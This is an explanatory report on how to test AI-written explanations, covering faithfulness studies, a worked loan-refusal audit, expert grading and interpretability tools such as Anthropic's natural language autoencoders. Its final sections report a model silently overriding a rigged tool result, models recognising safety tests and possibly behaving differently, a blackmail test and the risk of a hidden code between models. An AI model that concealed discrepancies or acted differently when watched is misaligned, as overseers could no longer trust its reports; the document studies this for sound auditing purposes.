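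*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain from explanations was 35.9% with the models' own and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across five families, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 points larger with a model's own explanations. This consistent advantage suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the gain came from information that another model could have supplied by generating a good reason for the answer.

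The choice of predictor affects the result too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both AI judges and people predict older models' answers to yes/no questions. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions and on which AI judge they used. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted more of the answers without them. An experienced lender, who can guess much of a loan model's behaviour without help, may likewise gain less from its explanations than a novice.

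A study of messier data, real user conversations, gives reason for caution, though it bears only indirectly on self-explanations. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent search the conversations for unexpected behaviour, propose causes and test them by editing the prompts. A predictor then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The wrong options were causes plausible enough that the agent had tested them. None of the three tools tried for reading the model's internal activity made the predictor more accurate.

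Self-explanations may also be less useful for the unexpected behaviours. A patient's record has a short list of features, so an explanation that names two of them narrows the possibilities. With the unexpected behaviours, the predictor had to separate the real cause from several believable ones, and a fluent rationale that offers another believable cause may not help much. Reviewers more often face the second situation, because they rarely need an explanation for an unsurprising decision. A good average gain on routine cases is therefore weak support for relying on the explanation of an unusual one.

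Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and the models' predictions also improved on new kinds of prompt. Training the models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. The same paper cites a method by other researchers that raised scores by 35 points on a hint test but by only 2 on more general questions. A vendor's improved hint-test score may therefore not mean that its explanations have improved elsewhere.

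### Checking prose written from feature attributions

Checking a written explanation against its table of feature contributions catches errors such as a reversed sign, but does not show whether the explanation helps anyone understand the model.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared two ways of explaining models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method found the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer. The explanation either quoted that sentence in full in a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") or was a fluent sentence that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same evidence. Across three models, the template improved prediction of the model's other answers by about 14 percentage points on average, and the fluent version by about 2. The rewriting may have lost some of what made the original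 sentence useful. Templates also suit a lender because a program can fill them in without getting a sign wrong.

Reasoning traces did best in this study, improving prediction by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc rationales improved it by only 3 to 4. In Hong and Roth's study of yes/no questions, post-hoc rationales had done slightly better than traces. A ranking of explanation types from one task evidently doesn't transfer to another, so an organisation should run the test on the kind of cases it handles. The traces in this study also helped partly by giving information about the subject rather than the model. One model's traces improved prediction of its own answers by 24.0 points, but they also improved prediction of other models' answers by 18.2.

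### AI judges that score the writing

Developers often use an AI judge to score explanations for plausibility, coherence and ease of understanding. A judge can score thousands of texts overnight and will find the muddled ones. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high score means an explanation helps its reader do anything.

The prediction model forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris from its use in previous weeks, the time of year and public holidays. SHAP calculated how much each feature contributed to a forecast, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these contributions into narratives of up to 200 words. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, narratives of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality. The new study used 60 test weeks and collected 2,730 judgments on five tasks, with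 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also acting as judges in place of human readers.

In the first task, judges estimated how far off the forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. Judges who had the input data, SHAP values and the model's general accuracy figures were right 41.7% of the time. Those who also had the narrative were right 39.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two other tasks gave the judges more chance to use the narratives. In one, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked the judges whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Accuracy was 57.9% with the narrative and 53.3% without it. In the other, the judges studied five earlier weeks, with or without narratives, before estimating the error for a new week without a narrative. They scored 40.5% after seeing narratives and 36.4% after not seeing them. Neither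 difference was statistically significant, but the margins of error were wide enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The researchers also ran a placebo control. They repeated the error-estimation task and gave some judges a narrative written for a different week, which contained no information about the forecast they were judging. Accuracy was 45.0% with no narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, again with no significant difference. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively.

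Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of narrative text, rather than its content, inflates confidence. The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the first task, the narrative's effect on confidence was not significant (p = 0.62), and most of the rise came from adding both the SHAP values and the accuracy figures. The placebo experiment repeated that comparison and did find a significant effect for real narratives (p = 0.002), but the effect of placebo narratives was just short of significant (p = 0.051). Real and placebo narratives did not differ significantly, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion but could also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

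The clearest result came from the out-of-distribution task, which used inputs unlike the model's training data. The researchers falsified the previous weeks' records, making winter consumption implausibly low and summer consumption implausibly high, and ran the forecasting model on them. Judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They answered "reliable" more often when they had a narrative, on both falsified and genuine data. They identified 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative and only 15% with one. On genuine data, they correctly accepted 95.0% of forecasts without a narrative and 98.3% with one.

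These narratives accurately described the SHAP values for the false inputs, so a program that checked them against the table would have passed them. Neither language model's narratives made the judges more suspicious of a household that supposedly used very little electricity in winter. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing readers a separate warning before the narrative when an input falls outside the normal range. A lender could easily check each applicant's data this way, and should do so before generating the letter.

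It is uncertain how much of this applies to people. The researchers suspect that fluent text would sway human readers more easily, but they tested none. Trials that measure how often people accept wrong explanations are better evidence. The study also covered only one low-stakes subject and two language models that newer ones have since overtaken. It still gives developers good reason not to release explanations based on a quality score.

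The table sets out what each test can find and what a person still has to decide.

| Test | What it can detect | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Traces that omit a planted cue that changed the answer | Choosing cues that resemble the pressures in real files, and checking a sample of the AI judge's verdicts |
| Inserting an error into the trace | Written steps that the answer does not depend on | Whether the steps are sound, and what they leave out |
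| Changing an input that the rationale names | A stated reason that made no difference to this output | Which other inputs to try, and whether the changed case is realistic |
| Counterfactual simulatability | A model whose explanations do not help anyone predict it | Whether the explanation at hand is one of the misleading ones |
| Comparing prose with the attribution table | Wrong signs, ranks and values | Whether the words mean the same to the applicant as in the dataset |
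| Checking inputs against their normal range | Cases unlike those the model learned from | Whether the record is mistaken or the applicant is unusual |
| AI judge of text quality | Muddled or unreadable prose | Whether the explanation is accurate, and whether it helps its reader |

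## How an expert checks an explanation for accuracy and context

A letter can pass every machine test a lender runs on it and still mislead the applicant. The expert who reads it next should work through it in a fixed order:

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Trace each claim to the record or to the model's data.
3. Run a counterfactual test on each causal claim.
4. Look for what is missing.
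5. Ask whether local facts change the meaning.
6. Grade each fault by its consequence.
7. Accept, correct or reject the explanation, and record the reasons.

The following loan refusal is invented. A lender's model gives an average score of 620, and applicants need at least 550 to get a loan. One applicant scores 520. SHAP accounts for the difference from the average with four contributions: debt ratio −45, short residence −30, postcode −40 and income +15. A language model then writes her letter:

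> Your score of 520 was below our cut-off of 550. Your debt repayments take up 48% of your income, which lowered your score. You have lived at your current address for eight months, which also lowered your score.

Every sentence in the letter is true, but it leaves out the postcode, which lowered her score by 40 points. Without that deduction, her score would apparently have been 560, enough for the loan.

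### Claims and their sources

The letter contains five claims: her score fell short of the cut-off, her repayments take up 48% of her income, this lowered her score, she has lived at her address for eight months, and this also lowered her score. It also implies a sixth, that these are the reasons for the refusal. The expert should write that one down too so that it gets checked.

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar procedure for clinical reasoning. Annotators saw the full patient scenario and labelled each segment of an AI's reasoning correct, incorrect or uncertain. A correct segment had to be clinically appropriate, be supported by the case and include any qualification that would change its interpretation. "Uncertain" covered statements that sounded plausible but were too vague or lacked an important qualifier. The annotators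 judged each segment in light of earlier ones, which helps catch contradictions between segments that look fine separately.

The expert then checks each factual claim in two places. The payslips and credit file show whether repayments take up 48% of the applicant's income, and the model's input data show whether the model received that figure. If a clerk had typed 84 into the system, the letter would give the applicant's correct figure but misstate the one the model used.

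Whether an expert catches an error can depend on which document they check the explanation against. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, experts examined AI explanations of whether publications supported claims about cancer variants (genetic changes found in tumours). GPT-4.1 wrote that one publication had tested ibuprofen. The claim mentioned ibuprofen, but it was not among the therapies studied in the publication. Someone who compared the explanation only with the claim would have seen ibuprofen there and missed the error.

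*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* sorts errors in AI-written hospital records into three types that also apply to a loan file. An inaccuracy misreports something in the source, such as writing 84% instead of 48%. An omission leaves out something relevant. A fabrication has no basis in the source or contradicts it, such as a missed payment that appears nowhere in the applicant's file.

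### Why the expert has to rerun the model

An explanation can describe a real event but give the wrong reason for it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and general practitioners summarised simulated patient records. One AI-written summary reported a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but a doctor who checked the full record found that this was because the patient tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that shows how well the diabetes is controlled.

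That doctor could find the real reason because it was in the notes. Nobody writes down a model's reasons, so the expert has to test them by changing an input and running the model again. Subtracting the input's SHAP contribution, as in the sum that gave 560, is not a substitute. That contribution is an average over every order of revealing the inputs, whereas the expert wants to know what happens when only the postcode changes and everything else in the file stays the same.

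Suppose the postcode and the short residence partly overlap as warnings in the lender's model. Alone, the postcode lowers the score by 45 points and the short residence by 35, but together they lower it by 70 instead of 80. The postcode therefore takes off 45 points if it comes before the residence in the order and 35 if it comes after, so its average contribution is −40. The residence takes off 35 or 25, so its average contribution is −30. With the short residence already in the file, changing the postcode to a typical one would raise the score by only 35 points.

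| Input replaced with a typical value | Score by subtraction | Score on rerunning the model | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 565 | 565 | Loan granted |
| Postcode | 560 | 555 | Loan granted |
| Length of residence | 550 | 545 | Loan refused |

Subtraction gets the outcome right for the postcode but wrong for the residence, where it suggests that the applicant would just have reached the cut-off. The error can be much larger. Suppose another model lowers the score by 70 points for the postcode alone, by 60 for the short residence alone, and by 70 for the two together. SHAP would report the same contributions, −40 and −30, but a typical postcode would raise the score only to 530 and the lender would still refuse. The expert cannot use the contributions to tell the two models apart.

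To rerun the model, the expert has to choose a replacement postcode, and one from a wealthy suburb could make the effect look larger than it is. It is safer to try several ordinary postcodes and record the score for each. If the model also uses data linked to the address, such as local house prices, the expert should change that too, or the altered file won't describe a realistic person.

Both of the letter's causal claims pass the test, since the score rises when either input changes. But the letter doesn't show that paying off enough debt would get the applicant the loan, while just waiting until she had lived at her address for longer would raise her score only to 545, and she would be refused again.

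### What the letter leaves out

To find omissions, the expert has to start from the full list of contributions rather than the letter. The postcode lowered the score more than the residence did, yet the letter mentions the residence and leaves out the postcode. This omission matters because the rerun shows that a different postcode alone would have changed the outcome. Leaving out the income does little harm, since it counted in her favour but not by enough to save the application.

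Some omissions occur before the language model writes anything. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system that explains heartbeat classifications to clinicians and gives the language model only the features with the largest SHAP values. This keeps the text short, but the language model cannot report the omitted features, and ten small contributions can together outweigh one large one. An expert who compared the text only with the prompt would not notice these omissions. In the loan case, a limit of three features would still have included the postcode, so the lender needs to find out whether its own instructions or the language model removed it.

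The gap can also be in the evidence the AI system gathered. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and had them request test results one at a time over three rounds. In the last round, the models obtained only 25.7% of the available information, and several left molecular results unexamined. Even so, 91.1% of the evaluated reasoning traces reached a threshold proposed for high-quality clinical reasoning, while even the best model's overall accuracy was 68.1%.

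Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56), so the abstract goes too far in describing the scores as decorrelated from accuracy. But there were exceptions that matter to a reviewer, such as GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 8.90 out of 10 for reasoning and only 56.4% for accuracy. A well-argued reasoning trace does little to help the expert notice a test that the model never requested, so she needs a list of everything the model could have requested.

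### Facts that are not in the file

Suppose the expert knows that the applicant lives on a new estate whose first residents moved in ten months ago. Nobody could have lived there much longer than her eight months, so that figure is little evidence of how settled she is. The postcode's default history may come from tenants of flats that previously stood there. The letter is still accurate, but it would mislead a reader who didn't know this.

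The expert should not use this knowledge to make the explanation sound more sensible than the decision was. The model did count the short residence against the applicant, and the letter to her has to include that reason. The expert should pass the fact about the estate to whoever has the authority to reconsider the refusal.

Clinicians supply this kind of knowledge about medical data. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to predict which patients would return to the emergency department within 30 days. In 69% of the records, the patient's home environment fell under "Unclear/Other". The researchers say such categories represent missing or undocumented information. If an explanation lists an unclear home environment as a risk factor, an outsider may picture a patient with nowhere stable to live, while someone who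 works in the department would suspect that staff had left a field blank. To keep the model from treating blanks as behaviour, the researchers added a separate variable for whether staff had documented the information.

In business, the missing context is often how the figures came about. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models scenarios about companies' use of generative AI. Each scenario contained a correlation that did not justify a causal claim, for instance because there was no control group or because cause and effect could run the other way. The models withheld causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials with academic prompts, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when asked for practical advice. A manager reading such advice might know that the company gave the software to its most successful branches first, in which case the software may not have caused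 their success.

An instruction to write a refusal letter resembles the practical prompts, so experts should not treat "because" in an AI-written letter as evidence that anyone established a cause. Okumura also found that a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A lender could add that request before an expert sees the text. This would remove some overconfident wording, but the model would still have no information about the branches or the new estate.

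### Grading the faults and deciding

An expert who treats all errors alike will spend as much time on a wrong date as on a wrong reason. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automated grader marked 78 of a model's 1,664 answers as incorrect. An oncologist then reviewed all 78 without seeing the reference labels and separated the errors that mattered clinically from those unlikely to affect care. The oncologist also reviewed 38 pairs in which rewording the question had changed whether the answer was right. This approach saves a lot of expert time, but the expert grades only errors that the automated checks have already found.

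In the loan letter, writing "nine months" where the record has eight would be a minor fault. A moderate one might confuse the applicant without affecting what she does. Leaving out the postcode is a severe fault, because the postcode helped decide the outcome and she cannot contest a reason nobody gave her. Whether the lender should use postcodes at all is an ethical question, which cannot be settled by a rerun.

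The expert accepts a letter with no faults or only trivial ones. She corrects it if she knows what it should contain and has tested the replacement. If she cannot establish the real reasons, she rejects it. Here she can correct it by adding that the postcode also lowered the score, that a typical postcode with no other change would have brought the loan, and that a longer residence alone would not. She keeps the letter back while a lending officer considers the new estate. Her record might look like this:

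| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The score was 520 and the cut-off 550 | Scoring log, lending policy | True |
| Repayments take up 48% of income | Payslips, credit file, model input | True |
| The debt ratio lowered the score | Rerun: 565 | True, and enough alone to change the outcome |
| Eight months at the address | Address history, model input | True, but nobody on the estate has been there much longer |
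| The short residence lowered the score | Rerun: 545 | True, but not enough alone to change the outcome |
| These are the reasons for the refusal (implied) | Full contributions; rerun with other postcodes: 555 on average | Misleading. Severe omission, corrected |

A single score out of five would leave out most of what an expert finds. For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of questions about clinical nutrition in Indonesia, three expert raters scored AI answers and wrote notes on them. They gave some answers high scores even though they complained in their notes about repeated text or stray table code. They also noted unsupported additions that an AI judge had failed to label as hallucinations.

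An expert also needs to check an explanation against the record when readers are satisfied with it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found that AI-written text beside charts about a model's decisions raised 128 participants' perceived understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The experiment measured how well people felt they understood the system, and the loan applicant would probably feel that she understood the uncorrected letter.

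### How many faults clinicians find

Clinicians' gradings suggest roughly how often an expert can expect to find errors, but the error rates vary with the difficulty of the cases and with what the graders could check. Ahmed and colleagues' study is the closest to the loan procedure. Two reviewers independently checked 100 AI-written explanations of SHAP values for unsupported claims, comparing them with the values themselves, the patients' records and the cohort statistics. They found no errors in 99 of the 100.

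This is encouraging for explanations that restate a table, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The reviewers were a medical student and a graduate student, and finding one faulty explanation in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. None of the checks involved changing an input and rerunning the model, so an explanation could pass by accurately repeating contributions that mislead in the way the subtraction did.

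Doctors found much more to criticise when the cases were hard. For *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of each of 40 rare diagnostic cases, with fewer clues in each version. Doctors scored the reasoning of two models, GPT-4o-mini and a small medical model, on seven qualities. On the versions with the least information, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.881 out of 1 for communication but only 0.453 for diagnostic precision. Both models are well behind current ones, so the scores are probably out of date. The pattern is still a reason for caution, because the quality of the writing hardly fell when the diagnoses got worse.

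| Study | What the graders assessed | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 100 explanations of SHAP values | Two students, working independently | 1 explanation with errors |
| Shemtob and colleagues | 70 AI and 70 clinician summaries of simulated records | Seven GPs, three to each summary | 11 reports of inaccuracy in AI summaries, 12 in clinicians' |
| Ajmal M. and colleagues | 200 versions of 40 rare cases | Physicians, who gave 5,600 scores | GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5% as clues disappeared |
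| Braitsch and colleagues | 1,008 evaluations of reasoning on blood-cancer cases | The benchmark relied on an AI judge validated against one haematologist | Reasoning errors in 8.8%; 10 of the 93 errors were of high severity |

Shemtob and colleagues' study is useful because it includes a human baseline. Clinicians' summaries scored slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, but the AI summaries were less likely to leave out important information. An organisation that counts only the AI's faults may replace it with people who omit more. One limit of the study is that the seven GPs were co-authors. Another is that the blinding did not achieve much, because about 90% of the time they correctly guessed whether a person or an AI had written a summary.

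Other faults may be more frequent than invented facts, which attract the most attention. Braitsch and colleagues rarely found hallucinated information, and the most common errors included ending the search too early and sticking to a first impression. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists rated an AI's explanations of errors in reports at 4.63 out of 5 for factual slips, such as writing left for right, and 4.49 for interpretive errors, such as omissions. The gap was small but appeared for X-rays, CT and MRI. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had low potential for harm on average, and that different types of error may fall in different parts of a summary. A reviewer who knows where each type tends to occur can read those parts more slowly.

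### When two experts disagree

A lender can find out how much the result depends on the expert by having two experts check the same claims. Suppose they check 100 claims. Both accept 80 and both reject 8, so they agree on 88%. Of the other 12, only the first expert accepts 7 and only the second accepts 5.

That figure flatters them, because two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. The first expert accepts 87 claims and the second 85. If they made their choices independently, they would both accept 0.87 × 0.85 = 73.95% of the claims and both reject 0.13 × 0.15 = 1.95%, for an expected agreement of 75.9%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

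κ = (0.88 − 0.759) ÷ (1 − 0.759) = 0.121 ÷ 0.241 ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These experts' kappa is about halfway between the two. Of the 20 claims that at least one expert rejected, the experts agreed on only 8.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. If the experts had both accepted 44 claims, both rejected 44 and disagreed on the other 12, each accepting six that the other rejected, they would still agree on 88%, but kappa would be 0.76. When faults are very rare, a small change in the judgements can change kappa greatly. Ahmed and colleagues report a perfect kappa of 1.0 because both reviewers flagged the same single explanation. If each had flagged a different one, they would have agreed on 98 of 100 and kappa would have been about −0.01.

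Experts often agree that an explanation contains an error but disagree about the type. The experts in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* tagged AI explanations for types of error and helpful content. They agreed 60.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.30. When the researchers combined all the error tags into one, agreement rose to 74.8% and kappa to 0.44. A lender can therefore put more weight on its experts' decisions to reject a claim than on their statistics about types of error.

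Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Two people who trust the uncorrected loan letter would agree perfectly, and they are more likely to trust it if they read the AI's text before forming their own view. The 12 disputed claims are worth discussing one by one, because one expert may have looked at a document the other missed, or known about the new estate. If so, that fact should go into the file.

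### When the expert is the weaker judge

Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports on a working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington, two Harvard professors who run a service that pays academics to review drafts. They expected their research to justify human peer review, but it did not. They had Claude Opus write a review to match each of 134 human reviews from the service, which covered 124 papers. GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and preferred the AI review in every one. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King concedes that the service will have to change what it does.

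The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and ten pairs are too few to support a general claim, however many editors read them. Musgrave's more basic objection, in *The Machine Starts*, is that the judges did not see the papers under review. Like someone judging the loan letter without the applicant's file, they could tell whether a review was thorough and well organised, but not whether the weakness it described was real. Musgrave adds that the judges used a fixed rubric, whereas a good human reviewer picks out the few points that matter most to the field, and that the study had no placebo test to separate form from substance. But Musgrave had also given the working paper to Claude Opus 5.5, whose review made several of these same criticisms, so in this case the AI reviewer was right about the substance too.

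Experts qualified to judge the substance have also preferred AI answers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026) quotes a draft study of 16 American law professors who teach contracts from the same casebook. They wrote questions of the kind students ask, answered some of them, and judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between answers. When comparing an AI answer with a colleague's, they preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so much depends on which expert an organisation chooses. However, the study tested how well people write explanations, and someone who explains poorly may still be good at checking explanations.

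A test of error detection is closer to the reviewer's job. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish press report, describes a preprint that gave 15 language models three medical papers containing planted errors. In a 2008 study, 607 human reviewers of the same papers had found 27% of the errors. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the worst found more than half. The comparison is partly unfair because nobody had told the human reviewers about the planted errors or asked them to list every one. Many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. Even so, a model that continues checking after finding a serious flaw has an advantage at the stage where an expert searches for omissions.

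Ajmal M. and colleagues' results are a reason not to hand the whole task to AI. They gave four AI judges the correct diagnoses and asked them to score 142 outputs that physicians had marked as failures. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failures, and the medical model passed every one it scored validly. These judges were much weaker than the models in the peer-review tests, and awarding marks may invite more leniency than searching for errors. A lender cannot assume that its own AI checker is as good as the peer-review models, so it should test the checker on letters with known faults before relying on it.

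AI checkers seem most useful when they have all the information they need. In the cancer study, Gemini-2.5 detected that a publication had misprinted a variant as S80I where the rest of the paper had S80N, by working out which amino acid the genetic code specified. A tired expert could easily miss that error. Given the full list of contributions, a similar model would probably find the missing postcode in the loan letter before the expert did. It could not account for the new estate unless somebody had added that information to the file.

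## Checking AI-written accounts of what happens inside a model

Someone checking a description of a model's internal activity has no record of the right answer to compare it with, unlike the expert who checked the loan letter, who could open the payslips and rerun the model. As a language model reads, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations, and nobody knows in advance what the numbers mean. Another AI system can describe them in readable sentences, but a reviewer can check most of those sentences only by testing predictions based on them.

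### Labelling features and scoring the labels

Researchers often split a model's activations into features, patterns that tend to correspond to a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, has 24,576 features, too many to name by hand.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model can name the features inside a model. A program collects the texts in which a feature is most active and marks the words that activate it. The language model reads 5 to 20 of these texts and writes a short label for what they have in common. A scoring model then tests the label on other texts.

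*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes the common tests, which use texts that the labelling model has not seen. In simulation, the scorer reads the label and predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. Detection takes less compute because the scorer only predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, the scorer identifies which tokens activate the feature.

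One feature that Boggust and colleagues studied responds to the phrase "expected to". Suppose a language model labels it "talk about the future". In a detection test, a scorer uses the label to judge which texts activate the feature. Given 10 texts that contain the phrase and 10 random ones, the scorer might accept all of the first group and wrongly accept one of the second, for an average accuracy of 95%. The label is much too broad, but the score can still be high because random texts rarely include near misses such as "it will rain tomorrow", which fit the label but don't activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues therefore also have a model write new texts from the label and check whether they activate the feature. If only 2 of 10 new texts contain "expected to", the label scores poorly on this second test.

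Detection and fuzzing scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that two AI scorers were less accurate at fuzzing than simple rules based on the position and number of the marked words, which can be applied without reading the label. The paper concludes that its comparisons rank the scorers but do not measure the quality of the explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices about the labelling and scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores, so a reviewer should not compare scores from differently built pipelines.

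A label that passes these tests describes when a feature is active, but not necessarily how it affects what the model writes. To test whether the label also describes that effect, researchers strengthen the feature or switch it off while the model writes, then ask a scorer whether the resulting text fits the label.

People can also test a label. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that would not. The researchers then ran the phrases through the model. According to one label, "expected to" often indicates anticipation of future events. That is true, but it misled one participant, who offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss. The sentence strongly activated the feature, which responds to the words whether or not they express anticipation.

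On 9 of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with labels in a compact notation the researchers had invented as with labels in ordinary sentences. Short labels could also mislead. The label "days of the week" led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature because it responds to weekdays within full sentences. These misunderstandings arose even though the researchers had chosen features with accurate labels of both kinds. A reviewer with access to the model can run the same test in a few minutes by writing text that almost fits a label and checking how strongly it activates the feature.

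### Natural language autoencoders

A feature label covers one pattern across many texts. An auditor usually wants to know what a model was representing at one moment in one conversation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for this at Anthropic in May 2026. It works as follows:

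1. The researchers run the model they want to study on a text and copy its activation at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. The activation verbaliser, a copy of the same model, receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The activation reconstructor, a shortened copy of the model, reads only the description and produces a new activation.
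4. A program measures how far the new activation is from the original. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

The researchers report the match as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the original to the rebuilt activation) ÷ (average squared distance from the original to the mean activation)

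If the original activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A reconstructor that always produced the mean, whatever the description, would score 0. The systems in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser and the reconstructor learn from these guesses before the rewarded training begins. This makes the descriptions readable, but they start out as imitations of another model's guesses.

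The two models might develop a private code, so that the descriptions mean one thing to a reader and another to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

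### How Anthropic corroborated the descriptions

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian. They examined five such conversations, each involving a different language, and found the same early references to the language the model eventually used.

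This pattern led them to suspect faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such data. This discovery is strong corroboration because the data existed independently of the descriptions, and anyone with access could read it.

The check was less complete in another case. Testers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and attribution graphs, a separate technique for estimating which internal features affect an output, supported this.

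The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on where the mentions of deception appeared. A reviewer should treat the claim about planning as less certain than the account of where the number came from, which the graphs supported.

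Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the description to refer to a mouse. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but this worked only about half the time and some verses were garbled. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. This made the model more likely to give the odd number that the user had asked for. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the effect is harder to explain as the model repeating a planted word. But the underlying behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

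Claims about what a model suspects are the hardest to corroborate. Auditors want to know about suspicions that a model doesn't write down, because models that recognise a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

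Nobody can directly observe a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower it. For example, making the test prompts more realistic did not increase the measured rate of suspicion on any of 11 evaluations and reduced it on some, although several of the differences were within the noise. The researchers conclude that the measure can be used to compare conditions but not to determine how strongly a model suspects a test. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it might be in a test, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

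An AI grader decided whether each description referred to a test, and two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand to check it. They agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader reads descriptions much as people do, but all three could agree on what a description says even if it is wrong about the model.

### Which claims to believe

The descriptions often contain confabulations. One description of the couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated when this happens by running the Opus 4.6 system on ordinary texts, such as one about Korean historical records, and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the text.

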